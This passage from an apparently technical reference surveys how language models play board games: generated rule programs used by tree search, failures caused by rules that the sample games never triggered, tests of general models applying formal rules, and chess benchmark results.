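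Suppose the model first gives move A a 60% chance of winning and move B 55%. It then writes out the opponent's replies and finds that the best reply to A lowers the chance of winning to 30%, while the best reply to B lowers it to 50%. It should now choose B. This is the minimax rule from the start of this reference, without the averaging used in MCTS. In one chess position from the study, the model initially rated a move to d6 highest, then found the only winning move, a capture on g6, after looking one step further along its top three lines.

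Playing strength rose with tree size up to the largest tree tested, which had four moves per position and a depth of two. The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, but that figure does not measure whether the boards and values in the tree were right. The researchers ended these games as soon as one side had a decisive advantage, because the model sometimes moved aimlessly in won positions, so the ratings do not reflect its ability to finish a game.

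### Turning rules into a program

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, to write the forward model as Python code. The language model received the rules in ordinary language and five sample games played at random, and had to write functions that return the next state, the legal moves, the player to move and the rewards. MCTS then used this program to run 1,000 simulations per move.

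Each step of a sample game became a test. In the Othello example, a test would give the program the board after C4 and C3, play D3, and check that D4 had turned black. If the program failed to flip the disc, the system would send the error message to the language model and ask for a corrected version. The system kept many versions and chose which one to repair next at random, with better odds for versions that passed many tests or had seldom been repaired. It stopped when a version passed every test or after 500 calls to the language model.

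The five games without hidden information needed only 2 to 17 calls on average. On 10,000 new transitions, the programs were completely correct in four games and 99.93% correct in backgammon. Two of the games were new, so that the language model couldn't recall existing code. One was tic-tac-toe with four in a row on a 6×6 board, and the other was a small chess-like game with infantry, cavalry and generals.

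In the main comparison, the search played each kind of game 200 times against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. Gemini had the same rules and sample games but no list of legal moves, and an illegal move lost the game.

| Game | Search won | Drawn | Gemini won | Search wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 195 | 0 | 0 |
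| 6×6 tic-tac-toe | 182 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Chess-like game | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |

The forfeits show that Gemini could write correct rules for the chess-like game but could not reliably follow them while playing. They provide little evidence about strategy. Connect Four and 6×6 tic-tac-toe provide better evidence that search improved play, because nearly all of those games were played to the end.

Lehrach and colleagues also played their programs against the same search using the true rules, and report that neither side clearly won in any game. Their detailed results contradict this for backgammon, where the generated program lost 185 of 200 games. Its transitions had been 100% correct in the games against Gemini, but those games all ended in a forfeit and may never have reached the later stages. A rare error in the generated rules could have caused the losses, but the study doesn't investigate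 this.

Hidden information makes the task harder, because the language model must also write a function that guesses the hidden cards or moves. In gin rummy, whose scoring has several stages, the generated program still got about a quarter of new transitions wrong after 500 calls to the language model. It beat Gemini, which forfeited almost every game, but it forfeited 94% of its own games against search with the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues report that the method matched or beat Gemini in nine of ten games.

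### A missing rule

A program can pass every test and still lack a rule that the sample games never triggered. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured the effect of such a gap by adding a rule to the same chess-like game. If both generals are still alive after 100 turns, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides only about 2.5% of random games but roughly half of games between competent programs.

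If a rule comes up in a share $r$ of random games, the chance that $N$ sample games all miss it is

$$(1-r)^N$$

With $r = 0.025$, that is about 36% for 40 games and 88% for five, the number that Lehrach and colleagues used.

To isolate the effect of the rule, Aguilar Martín played MCTS using a handwritten program that omitted it against MCTS using the full rules. The program was right about more than 98% of the positions its search visited, but the player using it scored 40.4% over 2,400 games. A player with the full rules scored 49.5% in its place. The few positions the program got wrong mattered because they determined who had won.

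Aguilar Martín also had GPT-5.4-mini write 20 programs from a description that left the rule out. Nine passed all their tests, and the sample games for those nine had never triggered the rule. Those nine programs scored 34.5%. When the description included the rule, all 20 programs passed and scored 47.1%. Extra examples of the rule didn't help, because the language model never inferred the missing rule from them.

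This experiment shows why random games are a poor test, but not how often good descriptions lead to such faults, because the language model was deliberately given incomplete rules. In a small game with hidden information, replacing one of 2,000 random test games with one played by a competent program was enough to expose a faulty function. Aguilar Martín checked all 5,478 reachable positions in tic-tac-toe and found no error that would affect a search, but chess and Go have far too many positions to check this way.

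### Errors in a network and errors in code

MAV and a generated program fail differently. MAV may output the wrong board for one unusual position and the right board for a very similar one, and the error can't be fixed by editing a line of code, as it could in a program. MAV is also more likely to make an error as it simulates more moves ahead. A program that implements a rule correctly applies it correctly at any depth, but if the rule is missing, every search that depends on it has the same bias, however many simulations it runs.

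The program's advantage is that someone who knows the game can see which rule is missing from the code and add it. This is practical only if they know what to look for, so it matters who plays the test games.

MAV required billions of evaluated positions, but it could then evaluate chess positions well. Lehrach and colleagues' method needed only a description and five games. Its generated programs mostly relied on random playouts to evaluate a position, although the language model's own evaluation function helped in two games. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) aims to have smaller models write such programs, which MCTS can use without further training if they are correct.

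### General models without tools

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested whether general models can apply a game's rules themselves. They gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal logic language. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four, counting only answers that were right in every detail:

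| Task | Chess | Average of 35 games |
|---|---|---|
| State after one move | 85% | 95.6% |
| Complete list of legal moves | 15% | 83.9% |
| State after five moves from the start | 65% | 73.4% |

The chess figures probably rest on about 20 positions each, since all the scores for single games are multiples of 5%. The score for legal moves is low partly because one missing move makes the whole list wrong. Even so, a search could not safely rely on this model for chess.

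Replacing the names in the rules with meaningless ones lowered the five-move average to between 52% and 64%, depending on the kind of name. So the model used the written rules, but familiar words helped. The description of a farming game left out two sensible rules, but the models applied them anyway. This error is the opposite of the one in Aguilar Martín's programs, and it is just as harmful to a search that must follow the actual game.

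*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) reports that language models predict Go moves less accurately as the list of earlier moves grows, while KataGo, which receives the current board, does not get worse.

General models have improved quickly at choosing chess moves. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* put Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top of its chess leaderboard, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models. According to Chessdom, when the contest began in 2025, the models played using only text, with no tools and no check on whether a move was legal.

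Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests whether models can find the single best move in each of 100 new positions. No model reached 40% in December 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Five human players, most of them strong club players or better, scored between 40% and 75% on samples of about 20 puzzles, which were somewhat harder than the full set. The puzzles supply the current board, so they don't test whether a model can keep track of a game.

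A "language model" may also get its high rating from another network inside it. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents Queen, a Princeton model that combines a small language model with a network from Leela Chess Zero that reads the board. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports ratings of 2987 for the Leela network and 2697 for Queen. Without the Leela network, the language model rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.
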